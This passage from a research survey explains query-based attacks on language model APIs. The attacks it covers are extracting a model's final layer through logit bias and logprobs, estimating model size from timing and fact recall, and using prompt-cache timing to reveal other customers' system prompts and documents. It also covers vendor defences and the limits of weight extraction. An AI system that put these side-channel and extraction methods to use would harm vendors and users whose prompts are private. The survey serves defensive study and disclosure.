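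A published image also reduces the number of API calls that later attacks need, because anyone can use it to compute a complete output from the logits of only d tokens. For a model like GPT-3.5, that cuts the number of calls per output from 20,000 to about 800. This works only until the vendor next changes W.

Fitting a model's image is weak proof that an output came from that model, since anyone who has extracted the image can invent outputs that fit. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposed a stricter test. The model rescales h to a standard length, so the possible values of h lie on a sphere, and multiplying by W stretches that sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. Real outputs lie on this ellipse, which a forger can't locate from the image alone.

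Finding the ellipse is the same problem as recovering W up to a rotation. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) estimates that this takes around d³ API queries, where d is the hidden dimension, so doubling d requires about eight times as many. The computing time grows even faster. The 2025 work shows that recovering the ellipse is hard, but the 2026 paper notes that a forger might produce a single output on it some other way. Nobody has yet shown whether that is possible.

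### Defences and their costs

Carlini and colleagues told the affected vendors about the attack in December 2023. Vendors that had never offered logit bias, such as Anthropic, were not vulnerable. For the others, the simplest defence was to remove it, but customers had good reasons to use it, such as banning unwanted words or forcing a reply into a fixed format.

The researchers suggested replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which they thought would preserve some of these uses and still prevent the attack. By their mathematics, the list prevents the attack only if the API calculates logprobs before applying the ban. Otherwise, banning a token with probability p raises the top logprob by −log(1 − p), and the attacker can solve for p as before.

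A vendor could instead add noise to the logits. The noise would have to be the same every time a customer repeated a prompt, or an attacker could average it away. It would also make the logprobs less useful to everyone else.

A vendor can also mislead the attacker by adding false columns to W and multiplying them by random numbers. The researchers used this to make GPT-2 Small's hidden dimension appear to be 1,024 instead of 768. They kept the false columns small enough to have little effect on the model's predictions.

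Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt would stop an attacker from collecting d logits for any one prompt. But an attacker can open several accounts, so the vendor would have to track all its customers' queries together, which raises privacy problems.

The most thorough solution would be to switch to an architecture that doesn't restrict the output to a small subspace, but the vendor would have to train a new model. Carlini and colleagues considered one such design, which adds a non-linear step and a final layer wider than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that layer alone would have more than 10 billion parameters.

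OpenAI and Google chose a simpler solution and restricted the use of logit bias together with logprobs. Google did so first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. OpenAI's customers noticed the change before they knew the reason. In the developer forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, one user worked out that a bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the logprobs. An attacker could therefore no longer use a bias to bring an unlikely token into the list of returned logprobs.

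The same user had been raising the scores of a few chosen tokens so that the list would show only their probabilities. This is a harmless and convenient way to compare a model's confidence in several fixed answers. After the change, an answer appeared only if it was already among the most likely tokens, though OpenAI lengthened the list at about the same time, from 5 tokens to 20 according to users in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*.

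The restriction made the attack more expensive but not impossible, because an attacker could still search for the bias that changed the model's output. Carlini and colleagues estimated that using both features together made the attack about ten times cheaper.

### What current APIs return

OpenAI set shutdown dates in September and October 2026 for the chat versions of GPT-3.5 that the two groups attacked.

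OpenAI's newest models expose less. According to its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, customers can include logprobs and temperature in a request only if they turn reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow. OpenAI has since said that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't allow it either, so if the same rule applies to them, its strongest models return no logprobs.

A model's hidden reasoning would also be an obstacle. The attacks depend on comparing several calls that give the model exactly the same text. Hidden reasoning can differ between calls, so the logits of the first visible token would change for reasons the attacker can't see.

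The cheaper models GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, so the guide's rule doesn't stop them from returning logprobs, but they may not do so reliably. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested the previous generation with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five logprobs per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one and gave a server error when asked for more. One user later got 20 from GPT-5.4. The errors looked more like a fault than a policy, though an outsider can't easily tell which they were.

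Logit bias also remains partly available. OpenAI still explains how to use it on "supported" models in a help article, but the article doesn't list those models. The slow search should remain possible on any model where logit bias still changes which token is chosen.

Google's position is harder to establish. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, another participant told Podivin that Gemini did not yet support logprobs through its OpenAI-compatible interface. Logprobs might still be available by other routes, and researchers have obtained them from Gemini 2.0.

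Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that a list of 20 logprobs leaks information even without a bias. They used the list to find out how precisely a model stores its logits. Computers can represent only certain numbers, and a less precise format has wider gaps between them. In the 16-bit format BF16, for example, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Logprobs are logits shifted by one shared constant, so the researchers looked for a shift that would turn all 20 into numbers that a particular format can represent. With a single call to each model, they found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16.

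The loss of logprobs affects many customers who have no interest in a model's design. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, developers who had used them to measure how confident a model was in its answer asked what they could use instead. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin wants vendors to provide logprobs so that outside auditors can detect unannounced changes to a model. He makes this case mainly for open-weight models and those behind the frontier, where he thinks model stealing isn't a threat.

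APIs now commonly return only one logprob per token and don't allow logit bias. Ellis and colleagues found that these restrictions block the 2024 attacks but still let an attacker roughly estimate the model's hidden dimension.

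## Estimating size and architecture from timing and recall

The 2024 attacks gave precise answers because they used numbers from the model's last layer. An outsider who gets one logprob per token, or none, has to rely on weaker evidence, such as how long a model takes to answer and how many obscure facts it gets right. This evidence depends on the model's size or design, but also on things the outsider can't see, such as the vendor's hardware, so most of the results are estimates with wide margins of error.

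| Evidence | What it reveals | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Single logprobs from a very large number of samples | Hidden dimension | Off by 23% on average |
| Time to process long prompts | Number of layers and total parameters | Off by about 53% on average, if the hidden dimension is known |
| Recall of obscure facts | Total parameters | Usually within a factor of three |
| Recall of famous texts | A minimum for total parameters | From 11% to 86% of the stated size in tests |
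| Price and speed | Roughly, the parameters used for each token | A factor of two or worse |
| Faster answers to repeated text | Whether the vendor stores processed prompts, and one fact about the architecture | Yes or no |

### Hidden dimension from single logprobs

NightVision (Ellis and colleagues, July 2026) estimates the hidden dimension, d, from single logprobs, then uses response times to estimate the number of layers and the total size. Like the 2024 attacks, its first stage relies on the argument that a table of logprobs, with one row per prompt and one column per token, has a rank of about d.

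Filling the table is the hard part, because each token has to turn up by chance and the table must contain the same set of more than d tokens for each of more than d prompts. The researchers therefore look for prompts that spread the model's probability across many possible next tokens. Random five-character strings from character sets such as Arabic, Braille and emoji work well. Setting the temperature to 2, the maximum on most APIs, evens out the probabilities further. In one example, it cut the combined probability of the 100 most likely tokens from 68% to 14%.

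Even with ideal prompts, the attacker needs a huge number of samples. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 equally likely tokens, a given token has a 99.3% chance of appearing at least once in 500,000 samples from one prompt. But the researchers used 20,000 prompts, and the chance that the token appears at least once for every prompt is practically zero. With a million samples per prompt, that chance rises to about 40%. NightVision needs fewer samples because it drops the prompts and tokens with the most missing entries until the remaining table is full.

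The singular values dropped sharply at position d in the 2024 attacks, but they shrink gradually in NightVision's table. A program therefore looks for the bend in the curve and rounds the result up to a multiple of 128, since designers usually choose such multiples.

Ellis and colleagues tested this on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. Their estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average, but were exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. The average error was only 9% for mixture-of-experts models, but some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, had errors of 49% to 64%. The researchers suspect they took too few samples in these cases. A table that is too small can't reveal the full rank, so it gives only a lower limit. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated range was well below the true value of 4,096 even with the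 largest budget.

NightVision needs more than 2 × 10¹¹ tokens for a model with billions of parameters. That would cost $200,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, or $2 million at $10 per million. The 2024 attack on OpenAI's models cost between $1 and $800 per model. Ellis and colleagues understate the difference when they report that NightVision needs 12 to 190 times as many tokens. Their baseline is a slow version of the earlier attack that recovers logits for the whole vocabulary, although logits for slightly more than d tokens would be enough.

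Rate limits are an even bigger obstacle. Each call uses about 40 tokens, so 2 × 10¹¹ tokens would take five billion calls. At 1,000 calls a minute, that is more than nine years. An attacker would need many accounts, or an API that returns many samples per call. If OpenAI's strongest models return no logprobs, this stage won't work on them.

### Depth and size from response time

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can write its first token. In every layer, an operation called attention compares each token with the ones before it, so for long prompts the work grows with the square of the prompt's length, ℓ. For a model with L layers, Ellis and colleagues approximate the time to the first token as

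T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

Here β depends on the hardware and software, and α is a fixed overhead. The researchers estimate both from open models with known designs. They then time the target on prompts of several lengths and solve for L.

For example, suppose an open model with 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096 takes 4 seconds to process a long prompt, excluding overhead, and the target takes 6 seconds. The target's L × d must then be 1.5 times as large. If its hidden dimension is also 4,096, it has 48 layers.

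To convert depth into size, the researchers assume that the target has the same proportions as Llama 3 8B. For a vocabulary of V tokens, that gives a total of about

P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

With a vocabulary of 128,000, the target in the example would have about 11.5 billion parameters. If the attacker had wrongly estimated the hidden dimension as 3,072, they would have inferred 64 layers and 8.6 billion parameters from the same timings.

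Given the correct hidden dimension, NightVision's estimates of depth and size were off by about 53% on average for models with more than three billion parameters. When it used its own estimate of the hidden dimension, the average error in size was about 65%. Errors for smaller models were often above 100%, probably because attention accounts for less of their processing time. This stage takes only ten million tokens, which cost $10 to $100 at the same illustrative prices.

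The timing method would probably do worse on a commercial service. The researchers ran the models on their own servers, while a customer doesn't know which chips a vendor uses or how many other requests those chips are handling. Even in these tests, the Qwen 3.5 models needed a different β from the rest. If a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning adds a delay of unknown length before the first visible token. Timing is also a poor guide to the total size of a mixture-of-experts model, because most of its parameters are in the experts, which play no part in attention.

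### Why facts take up parameters

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from its recall of facts that can't be calculated. A model can calculate 17 × 24 without having stored the answer, but it has to store the year a particular bridge opened, or guess.

Storing a year that could be any of about 500 takes about nine bits. Li cites experiments in which models stored roughly 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a billion such facts would take up 2.5 to 4.5 billion parameters. Better training can improve reasoning in a model of the same size, but the model must still store any facts it can't derive from others.

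Nobody can count everything a model knows, so Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous ones. Some ask when a little-known museum or university was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one piece of their work. Models tend to learn the facts that appear most often in their training text, and larger models also learn rarer ones. Li tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted the line

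A = 0.159 log₁₀ N + c

A is the share of correct answers averaged over the seven levels, N is the number of parameters in billions, and c is a constant. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore scores about 16 percentage points higher. To estimate a closed model's size, Li measures A and solves for N.

The line fits the open models well, with size accounting for 91% of the variation in their scores (R² = 0.91). The size estimates are much looser, because a small change in A makes a large difference to N. One extra percentage point raises the estimate by about 16%, and ten extra points more than quadruple it. Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of the models, and a 90% prediction band extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction. For GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion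 parameters, with a band from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion. This band may be too narrow, because the line has only two calibration points above one trillion.

The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC then found in a critique, *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, that Li's code did not score the answers as the paper described, and that the estimates depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Li dropped the penalty and removed more faulty questions, and the estimate fell by about half.

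Tests of obscure facts stay useful for estimating size longer than ordinary benchmarks do, because newer models score no higher on them than older models of the same size. Across 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026, the score at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, it rose by about two points a month, so a size estimate based on that test would soon be far too high for new models.

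### A minimum size from famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measures recall with 37 well-known texts instead of trivia questions. Nearly all developers have probably trained on these texts, which include *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The model is shown between 4 and 24 words from a random place in a text and asked for the next word. Larger models answer correctly more often. Testing one model takes 123,000 queries, but because they are so short, the total cost would be roughly $100 or less at the prices listed for Claude Fable 5.

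The results for each model form a list of 444 accuracy figures, which a standard statistical method reduces to a single score, z. Nikolić used 19 dense open models to fit a curve that converts the score into billions of parameters:

N = 41.18 e^(0.62z)

When Nikolić left out each of the 19 models in turn, its predicted size was always within a factor of two of the true size. For models that might be mixtures of experts, Nikolić halves the prediction and treats it as a lower bound. The target should also be at least as large as the largest dense model it beats by a statistically significant margin, which gives a second lower bound. Nikolić reports the higher of the two.

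Nikolić checked the bounds on 16 open mixture-of-experts models and found them all valid, though some were far too low to be informative. The bound for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro was 111 billion parameters, but the model has one trillion.

The bounds are a rule of thumb that usually works, but at least one seems to be wrong. The lower bound for WizardLM-2 8x22B was 151 billion parameters. Nikolić lists the model's size as 176 billion, which is 8 × 22, but Mistral AI gave the total for the model it is based on as 141 billion, which is lower because the experts share some parameters.

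### Where the recall methods disagree

Nikolić calculated bounds for 21 closed models, and Li estimated the sizes of many of them. The table's last column gives Nikolić's estimates before halving.

| Model | Li's estimate and 90% band | Nikolić's lower bound | Nikolić's estimate before halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (503 billion to 5.1 trillion) | 433 billion | 866 billion |
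| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion (240 billion to 2.5 trillion) | 405 billion | 563 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (334 billion to 3.4 trillion) | 111 billion | 163 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (677 billion to 6.9 trillion) | 111 billion | 122 billion |

The lower bounds are compatible with Li's estimates, since a minimum of 111 billion parameters doesn't rule out a size of 2.2 trillion. But Nikolić's estimates before halving are well below Li's bands for the two OpenAI models, and the one for GPT-4.1 is one-eighteenth of Li's. The two methods roughly agree for the Claude models.

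Mixture-of-experts designs may explain part of the disagreement. Nikolić's curve comes from dense models, and it underestimated the total size of nearly all the mixtures in the test, sometimes by a factor of five. Li's line includes both kinds, and Li found that a mixture's total parameter count predicted its score better than the number of parameters it uses for each token (an R² of 0.67 against 0.41), presumably because facts are spread across all the experts.

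Differences in training can also skew the estimates. OpenAI may have trained its models on more reference material than other developers did, which would raise Li's estimates, or discouraged its models from repeating published texts word for word, which would lower Nikolić's. Among the open models, Li's line gives 490 billion parameters for NVIDIA's Nemotron, which has 70 billion, and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. One commenter on the critique of Li's paper expected the method to underestimate future models, because developers have little commercial reason to teach them very obscure facts.

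Refusals cause the largest errors in Li's estimates, because a refusal counts the same as not knowing. At one of the harder levels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 15% of the questions and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85%. Based on their overall scores of 72.6% and 51.1%, Li's line would make the newer model about 22 times smaller, which is hard to believe. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. Nikolić asks models only for the next word and, in one prompt, tells them to guess if unsure, so refusals are less of a problem there.

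Wrong answers to obscure factual questions can also suggest how models are related, because two independently trained models rarely give the same one. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both answered such a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, which suggests that they use the same weights. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the figure was below 10%, closer to that for models from different companies. Li takes this as a sign that OpenAI retrained the model between the two versions, although the number of shared errors was small.

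### Estimates from price and speed

Price and speed offer a check on these methods. To generate a token, a server has to read from memory all the parameters that the model uses for it. If they take up 200 gigabytes and the hardware can read 10 terabytes a second, generating one token at a time gives a single user at most about 50 tokens a second. A vendor can go faster by using more chips, but that costs more per token. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off in detail, including arithmetic, communication between chips and the number of requests a server handles together.

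Epoch AI used this kind of reasoning to argue that GPT-4o was much smaller than GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens a second at $10 per million output tokens. The original GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, cost $60 per million. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* assumes that the vendor could rent out each of its chips for $3 an hour, and concludes that only a much smaller model could comfortably run that fast at that price. Epoch AI's Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters. Thompson, who maintains a public table of model sizes, quotes Erdil's warning that this figure "could easily be off by a factor of 2".

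For GPT-4o, the kinds of evidence agree fairly well. Nikolić's lower bound is 111 billion parameters. GPT-4o's score on Li's questions corresponds to about 390 billion, with a range that includes Erdil's figure.

Price alone is a weaker guide because vendors choose their own profit margins. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, found that among models of known size, larger ones tend to have higher input prices. MIRI, a non-profit research institute, also found size to be a good predictor of price in *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), but some companies often charged up to ten times as much as others for the same model. MIRI concluded that many closed models probably sell at a substantial mark-up, so an outsider who ignored the mark-up would overestimate their size.

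Li measured the factor of 3.2 on models of known size, while Erdil's factor of two is a personal judgement about one estimate, so the smaller factor doesn't show that Erdil's method is more accurate. Speed also depends mainly on the parameters a model uses for each token, while recall depends more on the total. For a mixture of experts, an outsider with both estimates could roughly estimate how much of the model is active at a time.

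### What a faster answer reveals

A model processing a prompt calculates two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in each layer. In most language models, these depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 5,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are identical, so a server can store them after the first prompt and reuse them for the second. This reuse, called prompt caching, makes the second answer start sooner.

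*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much time caching saves for a seven-billion-parameter model on one data-centre chip. Processing a token from scratch takes about 0.045 milliseconds, while loading its stored keys and values takes about 0.00035 milliseconds. For 5,000 tokens, the difference is almost a quarter of a second, which a customer can measure over the internet.

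In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues used this difference to test 17 API providers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then timed the answer to a second prompt that shared the first 95% of it. For comparison, they timed answers to entirely new prompts. They took 250 measurements of each kind and counted a provider as caching only if the chance of seeing such a timing difference without caching was below one in 100 million. A test on a chat model cost at most $8.44.

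Timing tests detected caching at eight of the 17 providers but missed it at DeepSeek, whose documentation said it cached prompts.

The audit also showed that text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that converts text into vectors for uses such as search, must be a decoder if it is a transformer at all. OpenAI had not disclosed this. In a decoder, each token's calculation uses only that token and earlier ones, so stored results for the beginning of a text can be reused when the ending changes. In an encoder, each token's calculation uses the whole text, so a new ending makes those results useless. The model responded faster to texts that shared only their beginning with an earlier text. The researchers also checked that changing the ending changed the vector, which ruled out the possibility that OpenAI was returning a stored answer.

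### Other people's prompts

At seven of the eight providers, one customer's prompt could speed up the response to an unrelated customer. An attacker could therefore guess the beginning of someone else's prompt, send it, and learn from the response time whether the guess was right. If the guess is a company's system prompt, a fast response confirms text the company had kept private.

Song and colleagues tried to recover whole system prompts in this way, one token at a time. They trained a model to suggest likely next tokens and tested each suggestion by timing the server's response, after flooding the server with unrelated requests to clear the cache. They chose the correct token 89% of the time and needed about 111 queries for each token they recovered. But they ran this test on a local server, and they trained the guessing model on prompts from the same collection as the targets. Even for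 the 100 prompts on which they did best, out of 200, they recovered fewer than 12 tokens on average.

Gu and colleagues couldn't do this on commercial APIs. One extra cached token saves too little time to stand out from ordinary network delays. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first attempt caches the guess.

An attacker can much more easily check for a long text they already have. Song and colleagues built an application that summarised documents using DeepSeek's API, with all its users sharing one account. An attacker with a list of 200 documents could tell with 89% accuracy which of them another user had uploaded, and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. A law firm's competitor might use such a test to learn which merger the firm was working on.

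Some applications also store complete answers and reuse them for questions with a similar meaning. Song and colleagues tested GPTCache, a popular program that does this, by asking about a named person and a medical condition. A fast answer indicated that another user had recently asked about the same person and condition. With five differently worded questions, they detected 95% of the matching requests but wrongly flagged 15% of requests about the same person with a different condition.

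### Keeping the cache separate

The simplest way to protect other people's prompts is to give each customer a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expect this to preserve most of the savings from caching, because unrelated customers rarely send prompts that begin with the same long text. After they reported their findings in October 2024, at least five providers made changes, and OpenAI stopped sharing its embedding model's cache between customers.

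Separate caches don't hide a model's architecture, because an attacker can run that test with a single account. To prevent the test, a provider would have to turn off caching or delay cached answers until they took as long as uncached ones. Caching with a delay would still save the provider computing time, but customers would lose the extra speed.

Song and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the server reuses stored results only in blocks of several tokens, so an attacker has to guess a whole block correctly. With blocks of four, their attack still recovered 49% of tokens, down from 91.5%, and needed an average of 471 queries per token, up from 215.

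Services that sit between customers and providers can undo the separation between accounts. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts when customers connected directly. But OpenRouter by default sends many customers' requests through its own account with each provider, so the provider treats them all as one customer. Through OpenRouter, Fahey found signs of sharing at all three. The evidence was strong for Groq and Fireworks but weaker for OpenAI, where only 4.8% of the test prompts got a cached result, far below the 50% threshold Fahey had set for detection. Even that rate suggests some sharing, because random prompts should never match another user's by chance.

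Attackers can sometimes detect a cache match without timing responses, because Groq and OpenAI report how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache to help customers check their bills. Fahey warns that attackers could use this leak to reconstruct system prompts token by token and cites Gu and colleagues, but Gu's team had tried this and failed. The experiment shows only that an attacker can confirm a long guess.

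Cache sharing stopped when customers gave OpenRouter their own keys for each provider. Fahey also suggests that OpenRouter pass on an identifier for each user, so that providers could keep users' caches separate even when requests come through one account. Fahey first reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey gave it access.

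## What queries have not recovered

As far as is publicly known, nobody has recovered the full weights of a production language model through queries. The most anyone has extracted is one layer out of dozens. Some of the missing information is impossible to recover, because different weights or training data would give exactly the same answers. Recovering some of it would take an infeasible amount of computation, at least in the worst case. For most of the rest, no one has proved whether recovery is possible, and researchers haven't managed it yet.

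### Recovering a small network exactly

Researchers can recover nearly all the weights of some much smaller networks, made of layers of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative, so its output bends at the point where it switches on. Consider a network with one unit:

f(x₁, x₂) = 5 · max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 4)

If an attacker holds x₂ at 0 and raises x₁, the output stays at 0 until x₁ reaches 2, then rises by 10 each time x₁ increases by 1. If the attacker returns to that bend and raises x₂ instead, the output rises by 5 for each increase of 1. The unit's weights on x₁ and x₂ are therefore in the ratio 2 to 1. The position of the bend gives the constant, which is −4 if the weights are taken as 2 and 1.

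In a larger network, the other units' slopes are the same just before and just after the bend, so they cancel in the subtraction. The subtraction doesn't show on which side of the bend the unit is active. For example, 5 · max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 4) and 5 · max(0, 4 − 2x₁ − x₂) bend by the same amount in the same place. The attacker has to work out the sign of the unit's weights and bias separately. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can calculate the second layer's inputs and repeat the process.

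Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, trace this approach to a 2020 attack that extracted a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters, using about three million queries and less than an hour of computation. That attack's method for finding the signs of the weights took exponential time. A 2024 attack found the signs much faster in a network with 1.2 million parameters, but it started with the weights' absolute values already known. In practice, attacks rarely got past the third hidden layer. In deep networks, some units switch too rarely to provide enough measurements, and the attacker can mistake a bend from a later layer for one in the layer under attack.

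Liu and colleagues found ways around both problems and extracted almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight units. The copy's output was within 0.04% of the original's on 73% of the input space.

These attacks need the network's raw numerical output. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes an attack that uses only the label, such as "3" or "8". The label changes along a boundary made of flat pieces, which bends where a hidden unit switches on or off. The main advance was in finding the signs. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, the attack got 506 of 510 signs right, compared with 337 for the earlier method on the same measurements. It needed no further queries to find them because it reused measurements from the previous step.

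They then ran the whole attack on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, trained to recognise digits or clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of random inputs. Agreement on random inputs is better evidence of real recovery than agreement on ordinary pictures, because the copies that Jagielski and colleagues trained matched their target much less often on random noise.

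The label-only attack does not always scale well. A unit that is almost always active can block it, and *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that finding inputs that switch such a unit off becomes exponentially harder with depth. The same paper proposes inferring the unit's weights from the next layer instead, and Ito and colleagues adopted this technique. Other researchers have extended extraction to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), a label-only attack on a common type, convolutional networks with max pooling, is still an open problem.

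### Why this does not carry over to language models

Ito and colleagues assume that the target is a fully connected ReLU network running in high-precision arithmetic, and that the attacker knows its architecture and can submit any real numbers as input. None of these assumptions holds for a typical language model behind an API.

The most basic obstacle is that a language model accepts only tokens, while finding a bend requires changing the input by tiny amounts. There is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". The attacker can choose among an enormous number of prompts, but can't see or adjust the vectors each one produces inside the model.

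Most modern language models also use smooth activation functions such as SiLU, whose slope changes gradually, so there are no sharp bends to find. Normalisation rescales each vector as a whole, so changing one entry affects all the others, and attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. The effect of one hidden unit is therefore hard to isolate.

Numerical precision is another obstacle, because the attacks on ReLU networks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and some vendors store logits in 16 bits. One way to measure curvature is to combine four outputs from slightly different inputs and divide by 4h², where h is the size of the change. With h = 0.003, a rounding error of 0.06 in each output could change the result by more than 6,000. A larger h reduces this error but averages the curvature over a wider range of inputs. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) rules out these attacks even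 for its own 16-bit image models, partly for this reason.

Size is also a problem. The six-layer networks that Ito and colleagues extracted have about 14,000 parameters each, while LLaMA 65B has more than four million times as many.

### Extracting one block at a time

Three papers from August 2026 went beyond the last layer by assuming direct access to one part of a transformer. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) studies the feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately and contains a large share of a model's parameters. The researchers measured how the output of a block in a small image classifier curved as they changed its input. They used 8,193 queries to recover the directions of the hidden units' weights with an average cosine similarity above 0.91. They then fitted the remaining weights and put the copied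 block into the classifier, which gave its original answer on more than 92% of images.

Many language models use a more complicated block, in which two matrices process the same input and the block multiplies the results entry by entry:

y(x) = W_o(σ(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x))

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) separated the matrices by comparing the outputs for x and −x. Subtracting one output from the other removes the effect of the signs of W_g's rows, so an attacker can first find the rows' sizes and then use the sum of the outputs to find their signs. In high-precision tests on six layers from Qwen models, the copies had a median error below 0.001%. When the targets ran in less precise formats, the median error ranged from 0.3% to 4.6%, and no copy reproduced every stored weight.

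Shi and Fu's work is still far from an attack on an API. They fed vectors directly into the block and read its output, and an API customer can do neither. They write that inferring the block's responses from the model's final output "remains unsolved".

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, did the same kind of analysis for attention, which combines the outputs of several "heads" working in parallel. Their attacker sends one altered token followed by m copies of another. As m grows, each head gives the altered token less weight, at a rate that depends on that head's parameters. Measurements at 2H values of m are enough to separate H heads. Recovering the whole attention layer takes

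4Hd² − 2H + 1

queries, where d is the length of each token's vector. With 32 heads and a length of 4,096, that is about 2.1 billion queries for one layer. The proof also assumes exact outputs and lets the attacker use any vector as a token.

### Weights that no query can determine

Even perfect access to every layer would leave some weights undetermined. An attention head scores a pair of tokens x and y by multiplying them by two matrices, W_Q and W_K, and only the product of the matrices affects the score:

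(xW_Q)(yW_K)ᵀ = x(W_Q W_Kᵀ)yᵀ

Queries cannot determine an attention head's query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, individually because the head's scores depend only on their product. If the matrices were single numbers, 2 and 3 would give the same scores as 4 and 1.5. With matrices, multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix and making a matching change to W_K leaves the scores the same. For a head of dimension 128, this leaves 16,384 numbers that queries cannot determine.

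In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show that rotary position encoding, which many recent models use, removes most of this freedom. The encoding rotates the vectors by an angle that depends on each token's position, so changes still cancel only if they are compatible with every rotation. This leaves 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. The head's other two matrices, which determine what it passes on, keep the full 16,384, and the order of the heads is also arbitrary. The researchers proved that, apart from unusual cases, attention has no other symmetries, so complete knowledge of what an attention layer computes would in principle determine everything else about its weights.

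*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that in the feed-forward blocks of Llama models, as in ReLU networks, some weights can be scaled up and others scaled down to compensate, leaving the output unchanged. Less informative outputs leave more undetermined. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) points out that if an attacker learns only whether an output is positive, no set of queries can reveal its overall scale.

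These limits don't protect a vendor from theft, because a copy that computes the same function with different weights is worth as much to a thief as the original.

Some weights may also never affect an answer. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy model in which the inputs to one layer varied in only 8 of 64 possible directions. Weights acting on the other 56 had no effect, so 1,792 of the matrix's 2,048 parameters (87.5%) were impossible to recover. The layer's width was also impossible to determine, because adding two units that cancel each other leaves every output unchanged.

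Khilar thinks this is why nobody has extended Carlini and colleagues' attack past one layer. That seems too strong, because Khilar chose the 8 directions and real models may use many more. A thief also wouldn't need the idle weights. Khilar leaves a proof for realistic architectures as an open problem, so someone could still recover a working copy of a language model's inner layers.

### Copying the behaviour instead

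An attacker might not need the weights if the model's answers follow a simple enough pattern. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for such a pattern in a very large table. Each row is a possible beginning of a text, and each column pairs a possible continuation with a next token. Each entry is that token's logit after the beginning and continuation, minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

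The rank of this table is the model's *logit rank*. The attack on the last layer uses only the columns with an empty continuation, where the architecture forces the rank to be low. Nothing forces the rank to be low for longer continuations, but the researchers found that it was still approximately low in open models with one to seven billion parameters. It was not low in an untrained model they tested, so the pattern seems to come from training.

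If the logit rank is exactly d, every row is a weighted sum of d chosen rows. Everything the model needs to know about the text so far then fits into d numbers, x, and a very simple program can imitate it:

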